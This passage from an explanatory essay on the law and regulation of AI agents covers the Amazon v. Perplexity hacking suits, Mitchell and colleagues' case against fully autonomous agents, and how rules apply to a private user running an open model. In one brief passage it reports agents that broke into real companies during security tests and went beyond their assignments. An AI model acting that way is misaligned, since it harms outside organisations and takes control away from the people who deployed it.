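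The judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and worried that Amazon's theory might make ordinary customers criminally liable for using an agent. But their ruling was narrow, and a company that exercised more control over its agent, or whose servers contacted a website directly, might still break the hacking law. The court also left open claims based on contracts or on other kinds of harm. It let the decision stand on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

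In comments alongside McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman said that Amazon might sue its own customers if Perplexity is not responsible for the access. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate those customers through its terms of service. Goldman argued that enforcing every such term could expose people to liability for ordinary browsing, but that ignoring Amazon's clearly stated refusal would weaken a power that websites need against hostile visitors.

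Amazon then relied more on contracts. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint, which accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that was contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had already said that Muse could use passwords without seeing them.

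In the latest ruling, a federal judge dismissed part of Amazon's amended suit against Perplexity but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed, as Eslinger (2026) reported on 1 December in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. The device could be decisive if Perplexity's servers play a larger role on those devices than they do with a desktop browser. So far the case gives agents that run on the user's own computer some protection from hacking claims, but no right to use a website that blocks them.

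### Banning autonomy or regulating uses

Permissions and liability rules presuppose that people will build agents. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that some should not be built. They ranked systems by how much control the model has over the program around it. At the lowest level, the model's output does not affect what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses tools or decides whether to continue, and at the highest it writes and runs new code without human limits.

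They argued that risks to people grow as people hand over control. One of their examples was a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked other warning systems and found the mistake. A fully autonomous system with the power to retaliate might have done so before anyone checked.

The overreach cases support this argument. The agents that broke into real companies during security tests had legitimate assignments, so a rule against harmful goals would not have stopped them, but requiring a person to approve each new target might have.

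A general ban would be hard to write and harder to enforce. Many coding agents already write and run new code, and whether they do so "without human limits" can depend on a setting the user can change in seconds. A scaffold can also be short enough to copy into an email. Inspectors could examine commercial products but would rarely find a private program before it caused harm.

Rules about uses avoid some of these difficulties. A law on hiring can require human review whether the software is an agent, a simple scoring formula or something not yet invented. Employers are also easier to find than programmers. Their weakness is that a general-purpose agent has no fixed use. The scaffold's author in the Dublin case could not have listed everything customers might ask for, and regulators would probably not have classed the bookkeeper's request as dangerous.

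The better case for prohibition therefore covers only settings such as weapons launch and power grid control, where one wrong action could do great and irreversible damage. Legislators can identify those settings and the organisations responsible for them. For an agent that sorts email or books travel, limited credentials and a way to undo mistakes would prevent more harm than a ban would, with fewer drawbacks.

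### An open model at home

Most of the rules for AI companies do not apply to a private user, such as a teacher in Lyon who runs a small open model on her own computer, with a scaffold she wrote to sort her family's email and book holidays.

| Rule | Does it apply to her? |
|---|---|
| Laws against hacking, fraud and harassment | Yes, although many offences require intent |
| Liability for damage to others | Yes, if the ordinary conditions are met, such as carelessness |
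| Terms of the websites she uses | Yes, if she has agreed to them |
| Her bank's payment checks | Yes, regardless of which model she uses |
| The model's licence | Probably, but the developer is unlikely to learn of a violation |
| The AI Act's duties for deployers | No, while her use is purely personal |
| The AI Act's duties for model providers | No, these fall on the model's developer |
| California's and New York's frontier-model laws | No, these cover developers of very large models |
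| Admission checks and monitoring at an API | No, because she does not use one |

Retraining the model at home would probably not make her its provider under the AI Act. The Commission's guidelines generally set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which is far more than a home computer can supply.

She would become a deployer under the Act if she used the agent for paid work. If she published the scaffold, she might count as the provider of an AI system. The Act's exemption for free open-source software would cover much of what she published, but not a version intended for a high-risk use such as ranking job applicants.
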